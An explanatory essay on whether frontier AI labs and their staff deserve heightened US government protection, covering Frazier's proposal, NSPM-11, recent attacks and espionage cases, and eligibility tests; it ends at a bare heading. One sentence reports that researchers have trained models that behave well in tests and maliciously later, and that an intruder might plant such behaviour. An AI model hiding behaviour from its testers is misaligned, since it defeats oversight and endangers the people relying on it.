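# Which AI Companies and People Should Get Special Government Protection, and How to Decide

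## The proposal and the kinds of protection it could mean

Governments give some people and companies more security help than others. In the United States, the Secret Service guards the president and a short list of other people full time, and the Marshals Service hides witnesses whose testimony puts them in danger. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends military networks, gives technical support to companies that supply the armed forces. Since 2025 some writers and officials have argued that leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some of the people who work in them, should get similar help. This is usually called heightened protection, meaning government security help beyond the policing and advice that any firm or citizen can get. The dispute is over which companies and people should have it, on what grounds, and who should choose them.

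Most of the debate concerns frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models of the time, or ones close to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples, though the list changes as models improve. A lab's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, but they are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. A thief can get the file over a network or with an insider's help. The insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages the lab's work. Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying by foreign states, which may use hackers, insiders or both.

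### Frazier's proposal

Kevin Frazier's *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025), published in the online journal Lawfare, argues for protecting people as well as machines. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, lists five inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. He argues that export controls, cybersecurity, trade-secret law and the defence of power plants already partly protect the other inputs from foreign interference, while talent has almost no protection.

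Frazier mainly compares AI experts to nuclear scientists. He wrote shortly after Israeli forces killed nine of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in June 2025, and he cites research by Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark showing that attackers have captured, threatened, injured or killed more than 100 nuclear scientists since 1944. Attackers target these scientists because a weapons programme can depend on a few people who are hard to replace. Frazier argues that AI experts are also few in number and have great military value. As a sign of that value, he cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered members of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

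Frazier concedes that nuclear scientists typically work for a state, on weapons alone, whereas most AI experts work for private firms on technology with both commercial and military uses. A firm that values someone at $100 million has the motive and the money to guard that person itself, so the bonus is a poor argument for spending public funds. The comparison does show what a state may do to the staff of an enemy's weapons programme, but the official American warnings of 2026 about AI labs mostly concern spying and theft, which call for a different kind of help.

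Frazier sketches three models for protection at home. The most ambitious resembles witness protection, in which the US Marshals provide round-the-clock security, usually create new identities and often relocate people. Frazier doubts that AI experts would change their names, and imagines milder steps, such as moving a researcher who works remotely from a rural community to a city with a stronger police presence. Gathering several experts in one city would cut costs but make them easier to find. The scheme would have to be voluntary, because the US Constitution limits the government's power to interfere with where people live and travel.

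His second model is a subsidy for labs that improve their employees' protection. It raises fewer concerns about civil liberties, since the employer remains in charge. The third is a channel for labs and the government to share information. Senior staff would tell a trusted group at the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about planned trips abroad, worrying messages and suspicious activity. Frazier calls this a small step. It would work only if the staff trusted the officials with this information.

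He also proposes a clearer international rule on when AI experts may be attacked in war. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, except while those civilians take "a direct part in hostilities". It is unclear whether an AI researcher at a company with some military contracts does so, and lawyers tend to settle such questions case by case. Frazier hopes that a clearer rule would make states less likely to attack AI experts and then justify the attack under a loose standard. But the rule could also confirm that experts who build military systems are lawful targets. It would not protect experts from lone attackers or spies, who do not act under the laws of war.

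Frazier closes with several open questions, including which labs and individuals qualify. He acknowledges that his own list of experts is short and incomplete, and most of the people on it are famous founders and executives. But it is hard to lengthen or shorten such a list before settling what protection the people on it would receive.

### Seven forms of protection

Government protection ranges from emailing someone a warning to rehousing them in another city. The table lists seven forms, roughly from the cheapest and least intrusive to the most demanding. The last column matters because a rich company can buy some of them without the state.

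| Form | Whom it protects | Does giving it to one leave less for others? | Can a company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Company, and any person the warning concerns | Barely, if public; somewhat, if tailored | In part, but not secret intelligence |
| Named government contact | Both | Yes, once the official has too many cases | No |
| Help with staff vetting | Company | Yes, investigators' time is limited | In part, but not government records |
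| Cyber defence | Company | Little for software, a lot for emergency teams | Mostly |
| Site security | Company, and staff while on site | Yes | Guards and barriers, but not air defence |
| Bodyguards | Person | Yes, almost one for one | Yes |
| Relocation | Person and family | Yes | Yes, except for a new legal identity |

A threat briefing can be as simple as a public notice. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, issued a warning about distillation (NSA, 2026). In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains a cheaper one on the answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without stealing the weights. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese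 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said they had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since 2024. Any firm could read the warning, so it was ordinary protection and nobody had to qualify. Heightened protection begins when officials tell one lab what they know about a plan against it. Officials may have to reveal secret sources to do this, so they need someone at the lab they can trust with that information.

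A named contact is an official who knows the case and whom the company or person can call. This is close to Frazier's information channel. It costs the government little, but information flows in both directions, and some of it concerns outsiders, such as whoever sent the worrying message. Boguslaw (2026) objects in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months pushing for companies and federal police to exchange more information on US citizens. Officials should therefore consider more than the low cost when deciding how freely to offer a named contact.

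Vetting differs from the other kinds of protection because the person it examines is not the person it protects. Labs already do much of it themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and that it told investors it expects more approaches from people "seeking employment under false identities". A government could also check applicants against records of aliases and of contacts with foreign intelligence services, which no private employer has. Applicants would lose privacy and perhaps the job. The decision to vet should depend on whether a post gives access to the weights or to other secrets worth stealing, rather than on what the person in it deserves.

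Some cyber defence services are scarcer than others. Another copy of a scanning program costs the government very little, but a team cleaning up one company's network cannot work on another's at the same time. The United States gives some of this help to what it calls critical infrastructure, currently 16 sectors, such as energy and finance, on which the country depends. Companies in those sectors can get security software, help after an attack and tailored threat intelligence, often for free, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson adds that the label affects how agencies prioritise limited resources. One of those agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had lost about a third of its staff in a year by summer 2026, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview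 by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government.

Site security covers offices and the data centres where models are trained and run. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI and a building at Meta that most of the company's staff cannot enter. Governments do not need to pay for turnstiles, but a company cannot set up its own air defences against foreign drones, which have already hit Amazon data centres.

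Giving one more person bodyguards takes staff away from someone else. *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that threats against the people whom the Secret Service guards full time rose by more than 40% in a year, so the best-known source of government bodyguards has little obvious room for more clients. The price is also higher than Frazier suggests. He cites an estimate of slightly over $80,000 a year for one person in witness protection, and accepts that someone who stays in public view would cost more. Corporate spending gives an idea of how much more. Among US companies that pay for executive security, the top tenth spend an average of $1.2 million a year on protection teams, armoured vehicles and threat intelligence, according to Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026). Frazier puts the number of researchers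 behind DeepSeek's progress at about 200. Guarding a team of that size would cost $16 million a year at the witness-protection rate and up to $240 million at the corporate rate, though colleagues could share some of the guards.

Relocation may well be cheaper than bodyguards over time, but it comes last because it is the hardest on the person, who has to leave home and perhaps change names, along with their family. Witness protection is cheap partly because the witness disappears. A chief executive who gives interviews and testifies to Congress cannot disappear, and a researcher who publishes under her own name would have to give up much of her career to do so.

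Different people and companies need different kinds of protection. Suppose the head of a large lab receives death threats and her company already pays for guards. She still lacks information that only the government has, so she has a strong claim to briefings and a named contact, but a weak claim to bodyguards at public expense. A little-known engineer who can copy the model weights but has received no threats doesn't need a bodyguard. He should know how foreign spies approach people in his position, though, and his employer has good reason to want him vetted. A ten-person start-up with a training method that a foreign state wants cannot afford a security team, so free cyber defence may be worth more to it than to any of the large labs. Anthropic, by contrast, had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in all of 2025, according to *The hottest job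 in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

A single list of protected companies and people would therefore work badly for most of these kinds of protection. When help costs little and giving it to one recipient leaves no less for others, the government can use a generous test, because briefing a few firms that spies aren't interested in does little harm. The test for giving someone bodyguards has to be strict and applied person by person. Vetting should depend on what a person can access, so it might cover an unknown systems administrator but not a famous founder.

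### What the US government already does

The main instrument so far is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, but one paragraph, section 4(c), deals with protecting AI companies. It instructs the NSA's director, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of war and energy to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against distillation. They are to work through the NSA's AI Security Center and consult the president's science and technology adviser.

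The paragraph lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include":

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points
- assistance with personnel vetting
- joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone"
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which military suppliers receive.

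This covers much of the range from briefings to site security, but not bodyguards, home security or relocation. Section 4(c) also gives no task to the three bodies in Frazier's information channel. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI Director and the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, but the section assigns them nothing and does not mention the Secret Service. It mentions staff only as people to vet. In effect, the White House has taken up the part of Frazier's idea that helps companies but not the part that protects individuals.

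The memorandum gives almost no criteria for who qualifies. A company must be willing, and its technology must be among the "most cutting-edge". The memorandum defines eleven terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "steerability", but not "most cutting-edge". It sets no threshold for revenue, computing power or capability, and provides no procedure for applying. Its closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that the agencies pass over has no claim under it. Agency heads' freedom to choose lets them move quickly, but also lets them favour firms they already know.

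Companies may also be less free to refuse than the word "willing" suggests. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the partnerships as voluntary, but also notes that the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. A company could in principle have a security partnership without a government contract, or the reverse. Still, a lab that sells to the government may hesitate to refuse help from the same agencies.

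The agencies' 120-day deadline was 3 October 2026, and it is unclear whether they met it. On 4 October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (he prefers "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI) to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. The announcement does not prove that any partnership existed, and Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the force.

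Firmer evidence of collaboration came on 8 December, when the NSA said it was working with AI labs to defend them against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency did not name the labs, describe the help, give a starting date or mention the memorandum. Its reference to people goes beyond the stated job of the office responsible. The web page of the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, formerly the AI Security Center, defines security as protecting AI systems, including their training data and models, from digital attack, theft and damage. An office with that remit can warn a researcher that a spy is interested in her, but a guard outside her house would have to come from elsewhere.

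These measures may not be enough. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). But they spoke six weeks after the memorandum, too early to judge its results.

### Secrecy, regulation and rescue

In its statement, the NSA also replied to critics that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and presented its work with the labs as protection. Reuters had reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on research into cryptography, the mathematics of codes, and that AI labs had paused work in the field under NSA pressure. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, says the possible rules include security clearances for sensitive code-breaking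 work that uses AI and a requirement that the NSA see significant findings first.

Protection and secrecy are easy to confuse because the same agency handles both and can describe both as keeping technology secure. They differ in whom they restrain. Protection restrains thieves and attackers and leaves the lab free to publish or sell its work, whereas a rule that the government must see a discovery first restrains the lab itself. There may be good reasons for such a rule when a discovery could expose the world's encrypted messages, but a company doesn't agree to it just by asking for help against spies.

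Regulation also restrains the company, to protect people its products might harm. Horizon explains that a separate executive order in June 2026 told the NSA Director to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The decision is used in a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with the government before release. A model could be dangerous enough to need testing even if its maker faces no particular threat from spies, and a company with harmless products could hold secrets that a foreign state badly wants. A list made for regulation would therefore identify who needs protection only by chance, even though using one list for both purposes would save officials work.

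Finally, a financial rescue keeps a company from failing. Security help doesn't, since a lab with secure weights could still lose to better competitors or go bankrupt. The difference is less clear for Frazier's subsidy. Competition gives labs a reason to underspend on security, because a rival that skips the expense can put the money into its next model. RAND, a research institute, names competitive pressures as part of the background to the debate over whether the government should promote better security at AI developers. A subsidy is protection if it pays for guards or locks that a lab would otherwise have gone without, but it just adds to the lab's profits if the lab would have bought them anyway.

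## Why AI companies and staff might deserve more protection than others

Every firm has secrets and many chief executives have enemies, so anyone who wants the government to do more for AI companies than for others has to say what is different about them. Frazier and others who favour heightened protection rely, more or less openly, on four claims:

1. Violent attackers and foreign spies target AI companies and the people who work in them.
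2. When such an attack succeeds, it harms the public as well as the firm.
3. The companies and their staff cannot protect themselves well enough.
4. Government help would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

All four conditions must be true of the same target and the same form of protection. It isn't enough that one target, a rich executive, has been threatened and another, a small start-up, cannot afford guards.

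### Attacks and spying cases

The best-known attack on an AI executive took place in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) swore that at about 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses belonging to Sam Altman, whom the complaint calls "Victim-1", setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about the dangers of AI. The document's author wrote of having killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be investors or the directors and chief executives of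 AI companies.

Nobody was hurt. Besides the federal charges, San Francisco's district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes an FBI official calling the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).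 The FBI official and the lawyer may both be right, because a person can be psychotic and still plan. Either way, an agency that watches foreign intelligence services would probably not have noticed him.

Two days after the fire, someone fired shots at Altman's home from a car. Shapiro's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) reports that police arrested two people, but that it was unclear whether they had meant to target the house. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* reports that police booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. This evidence isn't enough to count the shooting as an attack on an AI executive.

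In November 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, over the surveillance of staff at a technology and defence company. The indictment does not name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir. Investigators allege that D'iu's handlers sent him "target packages" on employees, with their home addresses, relatives, career histories and supposed strengths and weaknesses. He allegedly knocked on employees' doors while posing as a food delivery driver to check who lived there, photographed laptop screens at cafés near the office, and followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles, until she called the police and found a patrol car. The charges include acting as a Russian agent and interstate stalking. The court filings do not say whether he obtained any employee's data.

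*Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026) reports that, according to the US attorney in the case, Russia had targeted the staff "because of that company's assistance to Ukraine in its war with Russia". AI itself therefore does not seem to have been the motive. If the charges are true, a foreign state was willing to pursue individual technology workers to their homes, but it might have ignored a company with equally good AI that had not helped Ukraine.

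On 9 October investigators arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of planting an audio recorder in a room where the company's executives meet. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper behind a television, about two days after it was installed. Prosecutors later told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he had booked a one-way flight there (*OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, ABC News, 2026). These allegations suggest a possible motive, but they don't establish that the Saudi government ordered the bugging, and the law presumes Alfozan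 innocent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Only one of these cases has led to a jury conviction, that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer also known as Leon Ding. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account, and he had ties to technology companies in China.

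*Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2026) presents a hypothetical in which the head of a major chip maker admits to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. In the scenario, the officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and news reports say that surveillance caught her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. The company's board opens an investigation but does not believe that the affair compromised company secrets or national security. The executive resigns, and the board then reinstates him at the president's behest. He confirms only the affair, and the spying remains an allegation.

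These cases are strong evidence that spies and at least one violent attacker have taken an interest in AI companies, but they don't show that AI staff are in more danger than other people. Only some of the cases involve frontier AI labs, since Palantir is a defence contractor and Nvidia makes chips. Executives in other industries also face violence. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, who ran the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Foreign states also steal from many kinds of company. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) cites estimates that intellectual property theft costs the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year across all industries. Showing that AI companies and their staff face unusual danger would require comparing the rate of attacks per company or per employee with the rate in industries such as weapons or pharmaceuticals, which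 can't be done from a handful of well-publicised cases.

Some of the strongest warnings also come from people who sell security. Constantin reports that the head of Strider, a security company, thinks foreign states target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries. CrowdStrike, which sells cyber defences, counted a 150% rise in Chinese cyber activity in 2024, a figure often used to argue for government help. Such firms' figures are useful because they include attacks that never reach a court, but the firms earn more when their customers are afraid. Court papers are a better guide to what happened in a particular case, although a complaint gives only the prosecution's side.

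### Harm to the public

The theft of an AI model could harm people who have nothing to do with the company, whereas a jeweller or his insurer bears most of the loss from a robbery. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion essay from 2025, makes this argument about labs' unreleased models. If China stole one, its hackers could use it to find unknown flaws in software and attack American infrastructure. Its developers could use it to speed up their own research, or distil it into cheaper models to get round US export controls on chips. The essay also warns of sabotage. Researchers have trained models that behave well in tests and maliciously later, and an intruder might plant the same behaviour in a model meant for the armed forces.

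All this is plausible, but so far it is mostly a forecast. Neither prosecutors nor the company has said that anyone took model weights in any of the cases above. The harm from a theft would also depend on how far ahead the stolen model was. The essay put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. If that is right, stealing a typical model would save China less than a year. A few months could still matter a great deal if the model was very good at breaking into computers.

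The essay also counts the damage to American companies' market position, but the public interest here is less clear. If a Chinese firm uses stolen work to sell a similar model for less, the lab's shareholders lose money, but its customers may pay less. A government can reasonably punish the theft, as it does in any industry, but lost profits alone don't justify more protection than other companies get.

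Violence against a researcher would have to harm the public in some other way, for instance by depriving the country of knowledge it needs. Frazier's comparison with nuclear scientists depends on this kind of harm. Jordan and Whitlark's count of more than 100 targeted scientists includes captures and threats as well as killings, and it begins with the Allied hunt for German physicists in the Second World War, which mainly aimed to capture them. The count shows that states have often thought such attacks worthwhile, but not whether the attacks worked.

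Attackers killed four scientists with links to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of its past weapons work. Iran nonetheless raised its uranium enrichment from 20% in 2010 to 60% in 2021, and by mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The killings may still have slowed work on weapon design, which was Fakhrizadeh's field and is much harder to observe from outside. Sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement also affected the programme over this period, so it's very hard to isolate the effect of the killings.

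A campaign against Egypt's rocket programme in the early 1960s probably achieved more. Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threats to the German engineers building the rockets, and most of the engineers left within a few years, although West Germany also drew them home with job offers. Egypt depended on a small group of foreigners it could not easily replace.

American AI research is less fragile. Thousands of people know how to train large models, and they take their knowledge with them when they change companies. If one lab stopped, several others could carry on. Killing a leading researcher would be a terrible crime and might delay a project, but it probably wouldn't set the country back much. The signing bonuses that Frazier mentions don't show otherwise. When Meta offers a fortune to someone at OpenAI, it is paying for an advantage over OpenAI, and the United States has the researcher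 whichever company wins. A small team with a method that nobody else understood would be more like the engineers in Egypt, but only until its members published or changed jobs.

An enemy who wanted to cripple AI research by violence would have to remove a large part of the workforce, but one who wanted to steal a model might need only one person with access. Each additional person with access is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Concern about public harm is therefore a much better reason for counterintelligence than for bodyguards.

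Violence can also harm the public regardless of what the victim knows. The first part of the document that police found on Moreno-Gama was titled "Your Last Warning". If attacks frightened labs into changing what they build, violent people would be deciding a question that should be left to voters and lawmakers. The same would be true if threats frightened AI's critics into silence. This is a reason to protect anyone who faces violence for taking part in the debate over AI, on either side.

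### What the companies can do for themselves

The big labs are rich and have begun to hire counterintelligence staff. Ma reports hiring data that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks the workforce. OpenAI hired 22 people for counterintelligence in 2026, up from nine in 2025, while Nvidia hired 16 and Anthropic hired 33, for a total of 71. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so their combined salaries come to roughly $14 million to $36 million a year.

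Some recruits have held senior government posts. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic's advisers include a former CIA deputy director.

But experience and money cannot give a company the powers of a state, as The Cipher Brief points out. It adds that some experts think nobody can currently defend an internet-connected system against a hostile state with commercial products alone. In the Palantir case, according to Martin, the company's cameras recorded D'iu's rented car outside its office on several days, but it took the FBI to search his home and intercept the forged identity papers his handlers had sent from Kyrgyzstan. The cameras also could not protect the woman he allegedly followed on the road.

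The Nvidia affair may be an even better example. In an opinion article, Durns cites reports that US intelligence agencies tracked the woman's contact with a Chinese intelligence officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. The FBI reportedly never gave Huang a defensive briefing, which is a private warning that a foreign service is targeting someone. If these reports are right, the government knew something that a company worth about $4 trillion could not have bought. Officials may have kept quiet because a warning could have exposed their surveillance. A briefing might also have failed. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time someone raises concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

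Some weaknesses, however, are the labs' own responsibility. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter control over which employees can reach sensitive information. A lab can introduce such controls without the government's help. It may hesitate because they slow its researchers down, but that is a normal part of running a business, and a lab that expects public help has less reason to accept it.

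The labs' hiring of security experts may even leave others less safe. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security company, told Reuters that there are too few experienced people to meet the demand. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, an expert who joins a rich lab is no longer available to a government agency or a small company.

### What government help would add

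In several of these cases, the victims got effective help without any special status. San Francisco police arrested Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters, where the company's guards had already confronted him. The Palantir employee called 911, and the police tracked down the car that had followed her. OpenAI's staff found the recorder themselves and went to the FBI. Any company or citizen could have done the same, so these cases support good ordinary policing as much as heightened protection.

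But all that help came after the event. The strongest argument for doing more is that officials sometimes know of a danger before the target does, as they reportedly did with Huang. It's hard to say how much harm earlier warnings would prevent, because spying that is abandoned or never noticed leaves little trace. Former officials also told Congress in July that US agencies had fallen behind China's efforts, and agencies that struggle to protect the companies and people they already cover may not do much better with new ones.

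Besides costing money, special protection could threaten civil liberties. Durns wants the government to reconsider rules that limit what the FBI can do on university campuses, where much advanced research takes place. He acknowledges that those rules exist because of abuses during the student protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s. Many people who oppose AI companies today are students or protesters, and almost none of them are violent. If officials treated hostility to AI as a warning sign, they would end up watching many harmless people to find someone like Moreno-Gama.

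Foreign-born staff also have reason to worry. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, which could tempt officials to treat nationality as evidence. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran a programme against Chinese economic espionage called the China Initiative. It dropped the name and the approach after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so a protection scheme that drove some of those researchers away would deprive the country of talent it was supposed to protect.

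Some kinds of protection intrude on people more than others. Telling a lab how a foreign intelligence service approaches engineers affects hardly anyone's privacy, while watching AI's critics or questioning staff because of where they were born intrudes on many people. Justifying those more intrusive measures would take far better evidence of benefit than anyone has yet offered.

### Three grounds of eligibility

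The argument so far mixes reasons that apply to different people. A ground of eligibility is the reason someone qualifies for heightened protection. Two grounds come from the four claims: the threat a person faces and the harm to the public if an attack succeeds. The third, service to the state, is the basis for the comparison with nuclear scientists, most of whom work for governments, and for the NSA's help to military suppliers.

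An investor whose home address is on a list like the one Moreno-Gama allegedly carried is in danger, even if she can't open any files at the company she backs and another investor could replace her money. The threat alone qualifies her for protection.

Suppose a systems administrator at the same company can copy the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has threatened him, and perhaps no spy has yet learned his name. He still qualifies on the ground of public harm, because people far outside the company might suffer if someone bribed or tricked him.

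An engineer who adapts AI models for a secret naval system might face no known threat, have no access to the original weights and be replaceable by a colleague. But if an enemy ever targets her, it will be because of work the government asked her to do, which gives her a claim to protection based on service, as a diplomat has.

The grounds for protection differ in whom they cover and what they justify. Protection against a threat serves the person in danger, who can normally refuse it, and it should end when the danger does. Protection against public harm serves everyone else, so it could justify vetting the administrator even if he objects. Service creates an obligation that can continue after the job ends, because an enemy may hold a grudge for years.

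Relying on only one ground would leave odd gaps. A government that based protection only on service would give none to a lab that refused military work, even if that lab had the most dangerous model in the country. If it considered only known threats, it would miss the administrator until a spy had approached him. The Palantir employees have a claim based on both threat and service, since someone allegedly stalked them because of their company's work in a war. Their service claim is weaker than the naval engineer's, though, because the work was for Ukraine.

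### Judges, election workers and abortion providers

If threats justify protection, many people outside AI have at least as strong a claim to it. In 2020, a lawyer who had appeared before the federal judge Esther Salas killed her son and wounded her husband at their home in New Jersey. Ruby Freeman, who counted ballots in Georgia in the 2020 election, was falsely accused of fraud and received so many threats that she left her home on the FBI's advice. An anti-abortion extremist shot and wounded George Tiller, a doctor who performed abortions in Kansas, in 1993, and another murdered him at his church in 2009.

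Judges and election workers can also claim protection because they do public service and because threats against them can harm the public. A frightened judge may decide a case wrongly, and if enough election workers resign, a county may struggle to count its votes. Congress has passed special laws to protect judges for reasons like these. Abortion providers mostly work for private clinics, so they can't claim protection on the basis of public service, but attacks on them can deprive patients of lawful care.

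AI researchers are more like abortion providers than like judges. Researchers and abortion providers both do lawful private work that some people consider monstrous and a few are prepared to kill over. The main difference is that a large AI lab can hire guards for its leading staff, while a clinic may struggle to pay for them. A temporary election worker certainly can't pay for them. If two people face the same danger, the one who can't afford protection has the stronger claim to public help.

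Unlike the other industries, the AI industry has secrets that a thief can copy and then use against strangers. That gives the government a reason to help guard those secrets and to pay particular attention to the employees who can access them. It does not make the lives of AI staff more important than anyone else's, so a researcher who receives death threats but has no access to anything worth stealing should get the same help from the police as a clinic doctor facing the same threats.

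## Which companies should count

The best reason to protect AI companies more than other firms is that a thief could use their secrets to harm the public. Public harm is one of three grounds of eligibility, along with threat and service to the state. But a company's accounts don't show how much public harm a theft could cause, so an official needs a criterion, which is a test, such as a revenue figure, that she can apply to each case in place of a ground. A criterion is over-inclusive if it covers companies that the ground doesn't, and under-inclusive if it misses companies that the ground does cover.

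### Borrowing figures from safety laws

Lawmakers, campaigners and one AI company have already drawn lines around the leading developers:

- California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on AI safety, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single calculations (10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
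- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a test in May 2026 that a company could meet in either of two ways. According to Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, it could spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or make at least $500 million a year from AI products and services.
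- Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower computing figure of 10²⁵ operations in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A company would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development.
- The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), another bill in Congress, uses no figures. Its "covered AI technologies" are advanced AI with critical capabilities that, in the judgement of the NSA's director, "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as cyberattack, biological and nuclear matters, persuasion and self-improvement.

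Nobody wrote these tests to decide whom the government should protect. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Kill Switch bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted labs to pass a safety review before winning government contracts, and Anthropic's framework would impose testing and disclosure. The Readiness bill comes closest because it is about theft, but it would only direct the NSA to write a guide to defending the technology, without entitling any company to help.

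The difference in purpose matters most for small companies. Safety rules cost money to follow, so lawmakers try to spare small companies, and SB 53's preamble mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Security help is a benefit, and a small company with a valuable secret may need it more than a large one. Developers also have reason to underreport the computing they used if they want to avoid a rule, and to overreport it if they want free help.

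In late 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that a 10²⁵-FLOP cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour richer labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small firms anyway, because of its second condition. Even if a low cutoff included them, an offer of free threat briefings would not hurt them. Sacks's objection would apply to a protection scheme only if the help came with expensive duties.

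### Training compute

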